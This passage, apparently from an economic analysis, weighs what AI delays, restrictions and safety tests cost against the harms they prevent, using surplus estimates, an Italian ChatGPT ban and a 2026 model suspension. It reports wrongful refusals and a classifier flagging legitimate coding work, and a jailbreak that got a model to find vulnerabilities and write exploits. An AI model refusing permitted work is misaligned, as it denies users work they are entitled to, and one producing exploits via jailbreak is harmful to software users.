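Revenue is easier to observe than surplus, but it leaves out what users gain above the price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate with consumer spending on generative AI of about $14.2bn worldwide in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by two of them, which put surplus at $97bn in 2024, compared with about $7bn of American revenue for four large companies.

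Time spent includes free use but doesn't measure how much each hour is worth. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. A better model might answer in one minute a question that used to take ten, which would reduce the hours but raise the value. Yang and colleagues decided against weighting activities by time because some tasks, such as choosing health insurance, are rare and brief but matter a lot.

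Another approach values free products at what they cost to produce. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) found that counting free content this way, including free versions of chatbots, would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to US economic growth between 2022 and 2025. The paper uses production cost to stay consistent with the national accounts and does not measure welfare, so its estimate leaves out any value above cost.

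Measured productivity captures some of the gains at work. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, describes a study in which 5,179 customer-support agents resolved 14% more issues an hour with an AI assistant, but adds that such gains don't automatically show up in firms' overall results. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. The Stanford estimate of $172bn is consistent with this, because it is only about half a per cent of US output and much of it comes from people using AI at home, which productivity statistics ignore.

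### Losing one model or losing them all

The Stanford question was about giving up every AI tool. When a developer delays its next model, users still have its current models or a rival's, so they lose only the extra value of the new model over the best one they can already use.

On the mean estimate, American users would lose about $20bn if they went six weeks without any generative AI. If they instead went six weeks without a new model that would add 5% to the value they already get, they would lose about $1bn. The 5% is an illustrative assumption.

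| Six weeks without | Using the mean | Using the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any generative AI | about $20bn | about $1.8bn |
| A model that adds 5% (assumed) | about $1bn | about $90m |

The $150m that users lost in the earlier example is less than 1% of the $20bn. That would be a reasonable estimate for a fairly minor release, or one that rivals could nearly match.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) provides some evidence for judging the 5%. It uses votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. It estimates that improvements in the available models raised consumer surplus per user by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. The lower figure assumes that people pick the best model for each request, and the higher figure assumes that they stay with a single company.

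That is 4% to 5% every six weeks if spread evenly over the year. A model that adds 5% by itself would match about six weeks of progress by the whole industry. That seems like a lot for an ordinary release, though perhaps not for an exceptional one. Caoui's paper is a preliminary draft, and its voters judged single answers rather than a month of use.

The same estimate suggests that if every developer fell six weeks behind and stayed there, users would get 4% to 5% less value at any given date, a loss of roughly $6bn to $8bn a year at the March 2026 level. A delay by one developer costs users much less, because its rivals' models keep improving and its users can switch to them.

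Many users would switch to a rival if an AI product were delayed or restricted. Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much less about which company they use than about having AI at all, and that they switch more often around major releases. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still with the same provider a year later. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 20.3% of paying ChatGPT users said they would go to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. That survey had only 69 such users, but its result fits the card data. Much of the developer's lost profit is therefore probably a transfer to rivals.

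The incremental loss probably falls on fewer people than the total loss does. Someone who wants recipes may not notice a six-week delay, but a programmer may have to go without a tool that can do a task the current one can't. Caoui estimates that greater model intelligence (measured by benchmark scores, reasoning and the length of text a model can handle) accounted for 71% of the gain in coding but a smaller share in practical guidance, where tone and formatting mattered more.

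### Wrongful refusals

When a safeguard blocks a harmless request, the user loses one answer but can still use the rest of the product. Her loss is the value of that answer minus whatever she gets by rephrasing the question, trying a rival's model or searching the web.

If every AI tool wrongly refused one request in 2,000, about the rate for Anthropic's newer classifiers, and each refusal destroyed the full value of an average request, American users would lose 0.05% of $172bn, or $86m a year. This is a rough upper estimate based on average use, since users could recover much of that value by rephrasing their requests.

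The loss is larger for specialists, whose requests are refused more often. If a security researcher values her AI tools at $500 a month and they refuse one request in 20, she loses $25 a month, assuming the refused requests are of average value to her. She may well lose more, because the refused requests are likely to be central to her work, and a refusal in the middle of a long automated task can ruin the work already done.

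A choice experiment could directly measure what users lose under tighter restrictions by offering them money to use a stricter version of the same model for a month. The payments they accept would reflect the nuisance of rephrasing requests and the risk of a ruined task, which a count of refusals can't capture. Researchers would need to survey biologists and security specialists separately, since a sample of the general public would include too few of them.

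### Losses outside the sale

Delaying a model can also harm people who would never have used it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out such effects, giving changes in the rate of scientific discovery as one example. They also leave out the profits of businesses that use AI.

Delaying an AI model usually postpones the benefits of research. If a new model would speed up medical research by 2%, going without it for six weeks sets the work back by a little under a day. For a treatment that will bring patients benefits of $10bn a year, that delay costs them about $23m. The amount the laboratory would pay for the model reflects hardly any of this loss, because the benefits go to patients. The total loss grows with the number of projects affected and with how much the model speeds them up, but nobody knows the size of that speedup well.

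Restricting a model can also delay cyber defence. Suppose a model helps defenders find 200 serious software flaws 18 days sooner, attackers have a one-in-10,000 chance of exploiting each flaw on any given day, and each successful attack does $5m of damage. Taking the model away for those 18 days causes about $1.8m in expected harm, most of it to people who rely on the software but have no dealings with the AI company. The restriction also has a benefit, because attackers lose access to the model too.

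### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Few AI products have disappeared suddenly enough for anyone to measure the effect, but ChatGPT did in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority acted against OpenAI over privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare the two groups.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the country banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also used tools for getting around internet blocks more often, which helps explain why the fall was so short.

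*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the effect depended on experience. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code in the short term after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's and did much less of a programmer's work, so the ban is now mainly of historical interest.

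### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 users worldwide lost access for about 18 days to Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*, researchers reportedly found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a related model that Anthropic offers mainly to vetted cyber-defence organisations. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order and called the jailbreak harmless, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*.

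The order applied only to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. But The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, even though the order didn't apply to them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

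No study seems to have measured what users lost as a result. The loss would be harder to measure than in Italy, because the model became unavailable everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. Customers had also had it for only three days, which is hardly long enough to build their work around it.

The Stanford figures allow a rough guess at the loss. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, so users lost only the extra value of Fable 5. About 19% of the people in the March survey used Claude, and they did not value AI significantly more or less than users of other tools did. If Fable 5 would have added 5% to the value Claude users got, 18 days without it cost American consumers about $80m. The 5% is again an assumption, and the estimate leaves out businesses, users abroad and anyone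 whom Mythos 5 would have helped to protect.

VTC News reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June, although some Americans said they had received nothing. The refunds transfer money from Anthropic to its customers, so they don't change the social cost of the suspension.

Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Anthropic had added a classifier that might flag legitimate coding work, and that until 7 July subscribers could use the model for at most half of their weekly allowance. BridgeMind, which runs coding benchmarks, said the model's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 because the new safeguards kept sending tasks to an older model. Nobody has independently verified those scores. If they are even roughly right, some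 programmers may have lost more from the safeguards, which remained in place, than from the 18 days without the model.

### Compulsive use and collective traps

All of these estimates assume that people are better off with what they would pay to keep, which is doubtful when use is compulsive. A person who talks to a chatbot every night and wishes she could stop might still demand $500 to give it up for a month, and the survey would count that $500 as a benefit to her. About a fifth of respondents in March 2026 used AI for what the questionnaire called self-expression, which includes chitchat, relationships and role play. These people tended to value AI more highly.

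A few high values make up so much of the total that even rare compulsion could matter. If 3% of users were compulsive and the calculation counted $500 for each of them, leaving them out would reduce the total by about $21bn. But people often use AI heavily because it is useful. Those who used it for work or technical help also placed higher values on it, and it would be odd to call an accountant's reliance on a spreadsheet an addiction. Researchers could distinguish compulsive use from useful use by paying people to stop for a month and then asking how much they would want to stop for a second month. A compulsive user might ask for much less once the habit had weakened.

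Dependence on AI can also inflate the estimates. Rinehart describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which those who had practised with GPT-4 did 17% worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. When a survey asks people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI, their answers include compensation for skills they failed to build while using it. They would not need that compensation if the product had arrived later.

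*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, which is that some people use a product mainly because everyone else does and would prefer that nobody had it. In an experiment with real payments, college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their classmates stayed on it, but would pay an average of $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. An ordinary survey would have found a large consumer surplus from products that, by the students' own account, made them worse off.

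The Stanford question also asks one person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student may want a chatbot because her classmates have one and the teacher grades on a curve. A job applicant may need one to write a letter as polished as other applicants' letters. Part of the compensation they would demand is for falling behind, and that part would disappear if nobody had the tool.

Still, most uses of AI are less social than TikTok. In the March survey, 83% of respondents used it to find information and 55% for practical guidance. Advice on fixing a boiler is just as useful when the neighbours can get it too. Even when people use AI to compete at work, they often produce something useful to others, such as working software or a faster reply to a customer. The trap argument therefore seems likely to reduce the estimates for AI, but probably not to make them negative as it did for social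 media.

This point applies more to a delay than to a ban on one person's use, because a delay keeps the new model from everyone. If a third of the assumed $1bn loss came from the wish to keep up with others, a six-week delay for all would cost users about $670m. The one-third share is a guess. The Stanford surveys did not include the question Bursztyn and colleagues asked their students, which was what they would want, or would pay, if everybody had to go without.

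## How can the harm that precautions prevent be valued?

Whether a delay is worth what users lose depends on how much harm it prevents. Economists usually value harm as probability times loss, as in the six-week example, where a one-in-ten chance of $4bn of damage counted as $400m. The loss is fairly easy to state for stolen money and broken machines, because they have a price. It is harder to state for the worst disasters that people fear from frontier models, where most of the loss would be deaths, which have no price.

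### Pricing a death

Government analysts price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which the U.S. Department of Transportation defines as the extra cost people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. It is based on how people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10m to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10m.

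The newsletter Platypus Economics applies a value of $10m per life to airbags, which cost Americans about $6bn a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2m per life. The benefit is then $50bn a year. The $1.2m is the cost of saving a life with an airbag, not the value people place on a life, which is probably at least that high.

If a life is valued at $10m, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, which Gilson (2026) puts at around $86,000. For all 340 million Americans, the total is $34tn.

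The method becomes less reliable as the risk gets larger. According to a 2024 U.S. Coast Guard memo, its figure of $13.2m reflects what people will pay to reduce low-level risks, such as $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Multiplying $10m by a one-in-two chance of death gives $5m. Few people could raise that much to avoid the risk, yet hardly anyone would accept it to run the risk, so the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept can be enormous for large risks. The problem is milder for a 1% risk of death, because many people could pay $100,000 over the rest of their lives.

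The value of a statistical life doesn't account for whether people face a risk separately or together. If each American separately faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, about 3,400 people will die. If they all face that risk together, there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that everybody will die, and otherwise nobody will. Preventing the deaths is valued at $34bn in both cases, because each person's risk is the same. Many people would pay more to avoid the shared risk, because everybody dying would also end the country and prevent later generations from being born.

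### Growth against extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones has used the value of life to study the most extreme shared risk, human extinction caused by AI. He is now on leave at Anthropic, but according to Platypus Economics he wrote both of his papers on the subject before going there.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, they choose how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. They should stop when

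- v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Since g/δ is 10, people should keep running the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

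| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a curvature of 1, a 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are, so a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. With a curvature of 2, well-being has an upper limit. On Jones's numbers, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today, which isn't worth much risk of extinction.

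The results also change sharply with the level of risk. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. That is below 6, the value people already place on life, so they should switch the AI off at once. Jones admits that he made up both rates.

In his second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. With a curvature of 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% justifies a risk of at most 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Medical progress affects the acceptable risk far more than growth does because extra consumption is worth less and less to people who are already rich, while extra years of life directly offset the years put at risk.

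It isn't obvious which curvature to use. Jones prefers values above 1, because at 1 or below people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gives a range of 0.3 to 0.8 in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, his 2023 slides responding to Jones's later paper. He derives this range from studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. Those studies cover ordinary incomes, so it would be rash to rely on them for people 55 times richer.

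Jones acknowledges two further difficulties. His models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think the first is worse. Poorer people also gain more from extra consumption, so they would accept risks that richer people would refuse, and no single cutoff for acceptable risk suits both.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

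In the later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much people should spend on making it safer. He writes the risk of extinction as

- δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if people spend nothing, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. In his baseline the risk is 1%, realized once, after ten years. Unlimited spending would remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. He has no data on how well such spending works, so he also tries a wide range of values.

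In the baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of them and zero in the other third. Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310bn a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

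The baseline share of 15.8% of GDP a year looks too high on the paper's own assumptions. Jones values the rest of an average life, ten years from now, at about 120 years of consumption, and his model treats consumption and GDP as the same. Removing the whole 1% risk would therefore be worth 1.2 years of GDP, or 12% a year for ten years. Removing a third of the risk would be worth only 4% a year, so paying 15.8% a year to do that can't make sense. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare one year's cost with a benefit that takes ten years of spending to obtain.

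Counting the cost for all ten years reduces the best amount to spend in the baseline to zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. With a risk of 5% instead of 1%, the best amount in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

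A result from information security supports this. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. Applied to Jones's baseline, this limit would be about 4.5% of GDP a year.

His more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, could still be right. The formula assumes that early spending achieves very little, since a year's spending at 1% of GDP, or $310bn, removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If that spending instead cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the benefit would be worth $10,000 to each American, or $3.4tn altogether, eleven times the cost. So the case depends mainly on how much the first few hundred billion dollars would achieve, which nobody has measured.

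Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in preventing extinction but doubts that nations will. A country that does so protects everyone else too, so each would like the others to pay. Some might speed up their own AI work while others slow down. She also doubts that societies value survival at the sum of the values of individual lives. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3bn on planetary defence to lower by 1.2 in 100,000 the ten-year risk that an asteroid would wipe out its population. That implies a value of about $0.75m per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for people ten years from now.

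The asteroid figure is weak evidence because the programme may have cost less than people would have been willing to pay for it. Americans pay $1.2m per life saved by airbags, but that does not mean they value a life at $1.2m. Chevalier's inference requires that spending more would have bought proportionally more safety, which she acknowledges may not be true.

Other critics question whether the risk is real. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and doesn't consider what incentives it would have. Lashkari suggests that the wording of the surveys may have biased the researchers' answers. He also points out that most proposals for making AI safer would affect its development, so the cost of safety can't easily be separated from the cost of slower progress.

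Still, Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, even without concern for the distant future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Break-even analysis

When people can't agree on the probability of a harm, an analyst can instead calculate how much a precaution would have to reduce it to be worth the cost. The six weeks of tests cost society $270m, so they break even if they reduce the probability of a $100bn harm by 0.27 percentage points. Spending $310bn to prevent the deaths of all Americans breaks even if it reduces the probability of that outcome by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000.

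This makes discussion easier, because people can consider whether a particular set of tests could prevent one disaster in every 370 releases instead of having to estimate the risk of disaster from scratch. But a developer may still think a reduction of 0.27 percentage points is implausible while a critic thinks it is modest, and there may be no evidence to settle the disagreement.

### Fat tails

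Suppose that a $1bn disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, and that each disaster ten times larger is ten times less likely. Disasters of $1bn, $10bn and $100bn then each add $10m to the expected loss, and the total keeps growing for as long as the analyst includes larger ones. If each disaster is only five times less likely than the last, its contribution doubles at every step, and the largest adds more to the expected loss than all the others together. Such a distribution has a fat tail. Road deaths do not have one, because the chance of a million people dying in one crash is practically zero.

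The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails arise when people have to learn about a risk from little data. They can't rule out extreme outcomes quickly enough, and under standard assumptions about utility they should give up an unlimited amount to avoid them. William Nordhaus replied that this result requires special assumptions, in particular that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything.

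An analyst can avoid an infinite answer by capping the loss, for instance at the value of all the lives at stake, but the cap may then largely determine the result. The argument applies to AI in one respect, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one. It doesn't always favour precaution, though, because delay may also have a fat tail, for instance if the delayed model could have helped to stop a pandemic.

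### Planning for the worst case

Some people would ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this can be reasonable when people cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. As a general rule it is unworkable, because it would rule out even crossing a road, which carries a small risk of death.

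Economists have a milder version called ambiguity aversion, which Lashkari suggests adding to Jones's model. The analyst collects all the plausible probabilities and judges each option by the most pessimistic of them. Probability still plays some role, but the result depends on whose estimates count as plausible, so one expert with an alarming estimate can determine it.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law favours precaution differently, by requiring employers to take precautions even when they cost slightly more than the benefit. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has never fixed a single ratio of cost to benefit, but its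 guidance has used ratios from about two to ten, with higher ones for greater risks.

There are good reasons for such a margin. The firm that would have to pay usually supplies the cost estimate, and the people exposed to the risk may never have agreed to it. But the money could save more lives elsewhere. If one precaution costs $30m for each life it saves and another costs $10m, a country that spends $30m on the first saves one life when it could have saved three.

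### Weights for who bears the harm

Adding up dollars treats a dollar lost by a billionaire as equal to a dollar lost by a cleaner. Distributional weights correct for this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by

- (average income ÷ the person's income)^ε

Here ε is again the curvature of utility. If it is 1, a loss counts twice as much for someone on half the average income and a quarter as much for someone on four times the average. British government guidance uses 1.3. American guidance issued in 2023 suggested 1.4, but the government withdrew that guidance in 2025.

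An agency that uses the same value of a statistical life for everyone, such as $10m, already values poor people's safety at more than they would pay for it, because they can afford less than rich people. Weighting those deaths by income as well would adjust for income twice.

### One precaution under every method

Suppose that the six weeks of tests still cost society $270m, but the harm is now a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $100bn at $10m a life. Experts' estimates of its probability range from 0.05% to 5% and average 0.5%. The tests would remove 40% of the risk, whatever its size. Estimating that 40% is a separate problem, about the value of a test result. At the average estimate, the tests would reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points and prevent 20 expected deaths.

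| Method | Cost and benefit of the tests | Verdict | Assumption that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm | $270m against $200m | Don't test | A death costs $10m |
| Break-even | 0.27 points needed, 0.2 expected | Undecided | Which expert is right |
| Fat tail | $270m against $300m | Test | A far larger disaster is possible |
| Worst case | $270m against $2bn | Test | The most pessimistic expert is right |
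| Gross disproportion | $270m against a limit of $400m | Test | Safety deserves up to twice its value |
| Distributional weights | $180m against $200m | Test | Shareholders' losses count for a quarter |

The fat-tail row adds a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. Such a disaster would cost $100tn, so even this tiny reduction is worth $100m and reverses the verdict. In the last row, the owners of AI companies lose $120m between them, because the developer's $320m is partly offset by the $200m that rivals gain. If the owners have four times the average income and ε is 1, their loss counts as $30m. Users, who have average incomes, lose $150m as before. (Some legal theorists object to adding up many small burdens like these and setting them against a few deaths.)

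Even the first verdict is close. The tests cost $13.5m for each expected death they prevent, so they aren't worth their cost if a life is valued at $10m, and they fall just short at the Coast Guard's value of $13.2m.

Choosing only by the worst possible outcome would, oddly, mean rejecting the tests, because the disaster could still happen after them and the $270m would also have been spent. Sunstein's argument fits precautions that remove a danger completely, such as never releasing the model.

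Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, such as whether ten million deaths are possible and whether the pessimists are right, though these are very hard questions. Whether society should pay double for safety or discount shareholders' losses is a value judgment. There is also a risk of counting caution several times, since an analyst who adds a fat tail, takes the most pessimistic probability and then doubles the result could justify almost any delay. It is probably best to start with expected harm, include the larger disasters explicitly, and report the break-even figure beside the total so that readers can substitute their own probability.

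### Harms other than death

Health economists value illness by rating a year of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). Suppose a chatbot worsens a user's depression and lowers her rating by 0.3 for six months. She loses 0.15 of a healthy year, which is worth $37,500 at Jones's figure of $250,000 a year. If this happened to 2,000 users, the harm would be $75m. The main difficulty is knowing how many cases the chatbot caused, because people who are already unhappy may be more likely to confide in it.

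Strictly speaking, the money stolen in a fraud is a transfer from the victim to the thief, so it isn't a social cost. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal $1,000, and the victim also spends ten hours worth $30 each sorting it out and suffers distress that she would pay $500 to avoid, the social cost is $800. Most people would say $1,800, because they don't think a thief's gains should count. Either answer is defensible, but an analyst has to choose one and apply it throughout. Both leave out what other people spend to protect themselves from fraud, and the harm from their no longer answering some genuine calls.

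Privacy is harder to price, because people's valuations depend heavily on what they start with. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that didn't, then let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. The same gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay complicates estimates of what users gain from AI, and it means an analyst has no single correct price for a leaked conversation.

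Some harms remain unpriced. Lashkari lists mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of fulfilment through work as catastrophes that need not kill anyone. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly objects that models like Jones's count only consumption, utility or survival, and wants analysts to consider things like agency and relationships separately. Considering them separately would avoid false precision but provide no way to compare a loss of agency with $270m.

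Agencies can also stop pricing harms they used to price. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule on gas turbines in which EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other techniques. EPA argued that the old figures had suggested more certainty than was warranted, and it still planned to report the reduction in emissions. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* calls the change particularly concerning because lives saved and illnesses avoided are the most valuable benefits of such rules. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) took a smaller step in February by withdrawing its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life and returning to its earlier method.

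If a harm has no price, preventing it may be treated as worth nothing. The Coast Guard memo tells its economists that quantified costs and benefits shouldn't be the only basis for calling a regulation justified. Break-even analysis can help with such harms too. In the example above, the tests cost $70m more than the value of the deaths they are expected to prevent. If they also cut the chance of a leak exposing 50 million people's private conversations by 10 percentage points, they would spare five million people on average. The tests would then be worth running if sparing each person that exposure is worth at least $14.

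## When is a safety test worth its cost?

A test prevents harm only if someone acts differently because of the result, for example by withholding the model or adding a safeguard. The examples so far left out this step.

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision after seeing a test result. Two kinds of error reduce this value: false alarms, which flag a safe model, and misses, which pass a dangerous one.

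### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs society $10bn, and withholding a safe one costs $1bn, mostly in value that users lose. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 5% of $10bn, or $500m. Withholding it has an expected loss of 95% of $1bn, or $950m, so releasing it is better.

Now suppose that a test is available for $100m, including the cost of delay. It catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones. If the developer withholds the model after a flag and releases it after a pass, there are four possible outcomes:

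| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous and withheld | 4% | none | $0 |
| Dangerous and released (miss) | 1% | $10bn | $100m |
| Safe and withheld (false alarm) | 9.5% | $1bn | $95m |
| Safe and released | 85.5% | none | $0 |
| Total | 100% | | $195m |

The test reduces the expected loss from $500m to $195m, a gain of $305m, or $205m after paying for the test. A perfect test would reduce the loss to zero, so no test of this model could be worth more than $500m.

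The calculation assumes that withholding is the right response to a flag. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, society should withhold it when

- p × $10bn > (1 − p) × $1bn

which means when p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The test flags the model 13.5% of the time, and the model is dangerous in 4 of those 13.5 percentage points. After a flag, then, the probability of danger is about 30%, well above the threshold. After a pass it is about 1.2%.

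So about 70% of flags are false alarms, and a developer might reasonably complain about that. Society is still better off acting on the flags, because releasing a dangerous model is ten times as costly as withholding a safe one.

### When the result can't change the decision

The same test can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place.

| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without it | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Gain after paying $100m |
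| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Release | $100m | $100m | −$100m |
| 5% | Release | $500m | $195m | $205m |
| 9.1% (1 in 11) | Either | $909m | $273m | $536m |
| 20% | Withhold | $800m | $480m | $220m |
| 40% | Withhold | $600m | $600m | −$100m |

If the initial probability of danger is 1%, a flag raises it only to about 7.5%, so society should release the model anyway. At an initial probability of 40%, even a model that passes is too dangerous to release. The test is worth most near the threshold, where the choice between releasing and withholding the model is closest. With these costs and error rates, the test is worth its cost only if the initial probability is between about 2.5% and 28%.

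Catching a larger share of dangerous models doesn't always make a test better. Suppose the testers flag anything remotely suspicious, and so catch 95% of dangerous models but also flag 40% of safe ones. The expected loss from misses falls to $25m, but the loss from false alarms rises to $380m. The total is $405m, only $95m less than with no test, so the test no longer covers its cost.

A test may also be unnecessary if there is a cheap safeguard. If a $200m safeguard would make any model safe, society could add it without testing and lose only $200m. Testing first and adding the safeguard only if the test flagged the model would reduce the expected loss to $127m, but the $73m saved is less than the test's $100m cost. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests were in a somewhat similar position, because they didn't need to know whether the danger was real to guard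 against it.

### The same test for the developer

Suppose that the developer would earn $400m from releasing a safe model. It would earn nothing from a dangerous one, which it would soon have to withdraw, and it would bear $500m of the $10bn harm. It should withhold the model, as far as its own profit is concerned, when

- p × $500m > (1 − p) × $400m

which means when p is above 4/9, or about 44%. (If it kept the $400m even from a dangerous model, the threshold would be 80%.) A flag raises the probability only to 30%, and at that level the developer still expects to make $133m by releasing. Since it would release the model after either result, the test is worth nothing to it, although society would gain $205m.

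A more accurate test would hardly help. If it flagged only 5% of safe models instead of 10%, a flagged model would have about a 46% chance of being dangerous, which is just high enough for the developer to act. But the test would be worth only $1m to the developer, so the developer would not pay $100m for it.

Making the developer bear more of the harm has a much larger effect. With the original test, a developer that bore more than $950m of the harm would withhold the model after a flag, but it would have to bear about $3.45bn before it would spend $100m on the test. A developer that bore $2bn, for example, would act on a flag if somebody else paid for the test, but would not pay for the test with its own money.

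### Testing by limited release

Some harms show up only when people use a product. Guerreiro and colleagues model this case by letting a developer try its product on a very small group before selling it widely. In the version revised in January 2024, the developer first chooses how novel an algorithm to build. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to others is more uncertain. Whether the developer then tests the algorithm or sells it to everybody at once, it learns exactly how harmful the algorithm is and can withdraw it in the second period.

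Suppose general release would bring $100 in total benefits, all to the developer, and the harm would fall equally on 100 people, including the developer. Society should release the algorithm untested only if the expected harm is at most $1 per person, but the developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it will release the algorithm untested even if the expected harm is as high as $100 per person.

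| Harm per person | Developer's first choice | Society's best first choice | Developer, once the harm is known | Society's best choice, once the harm is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $1 | Release | Release | Keep selling | Keep selling |
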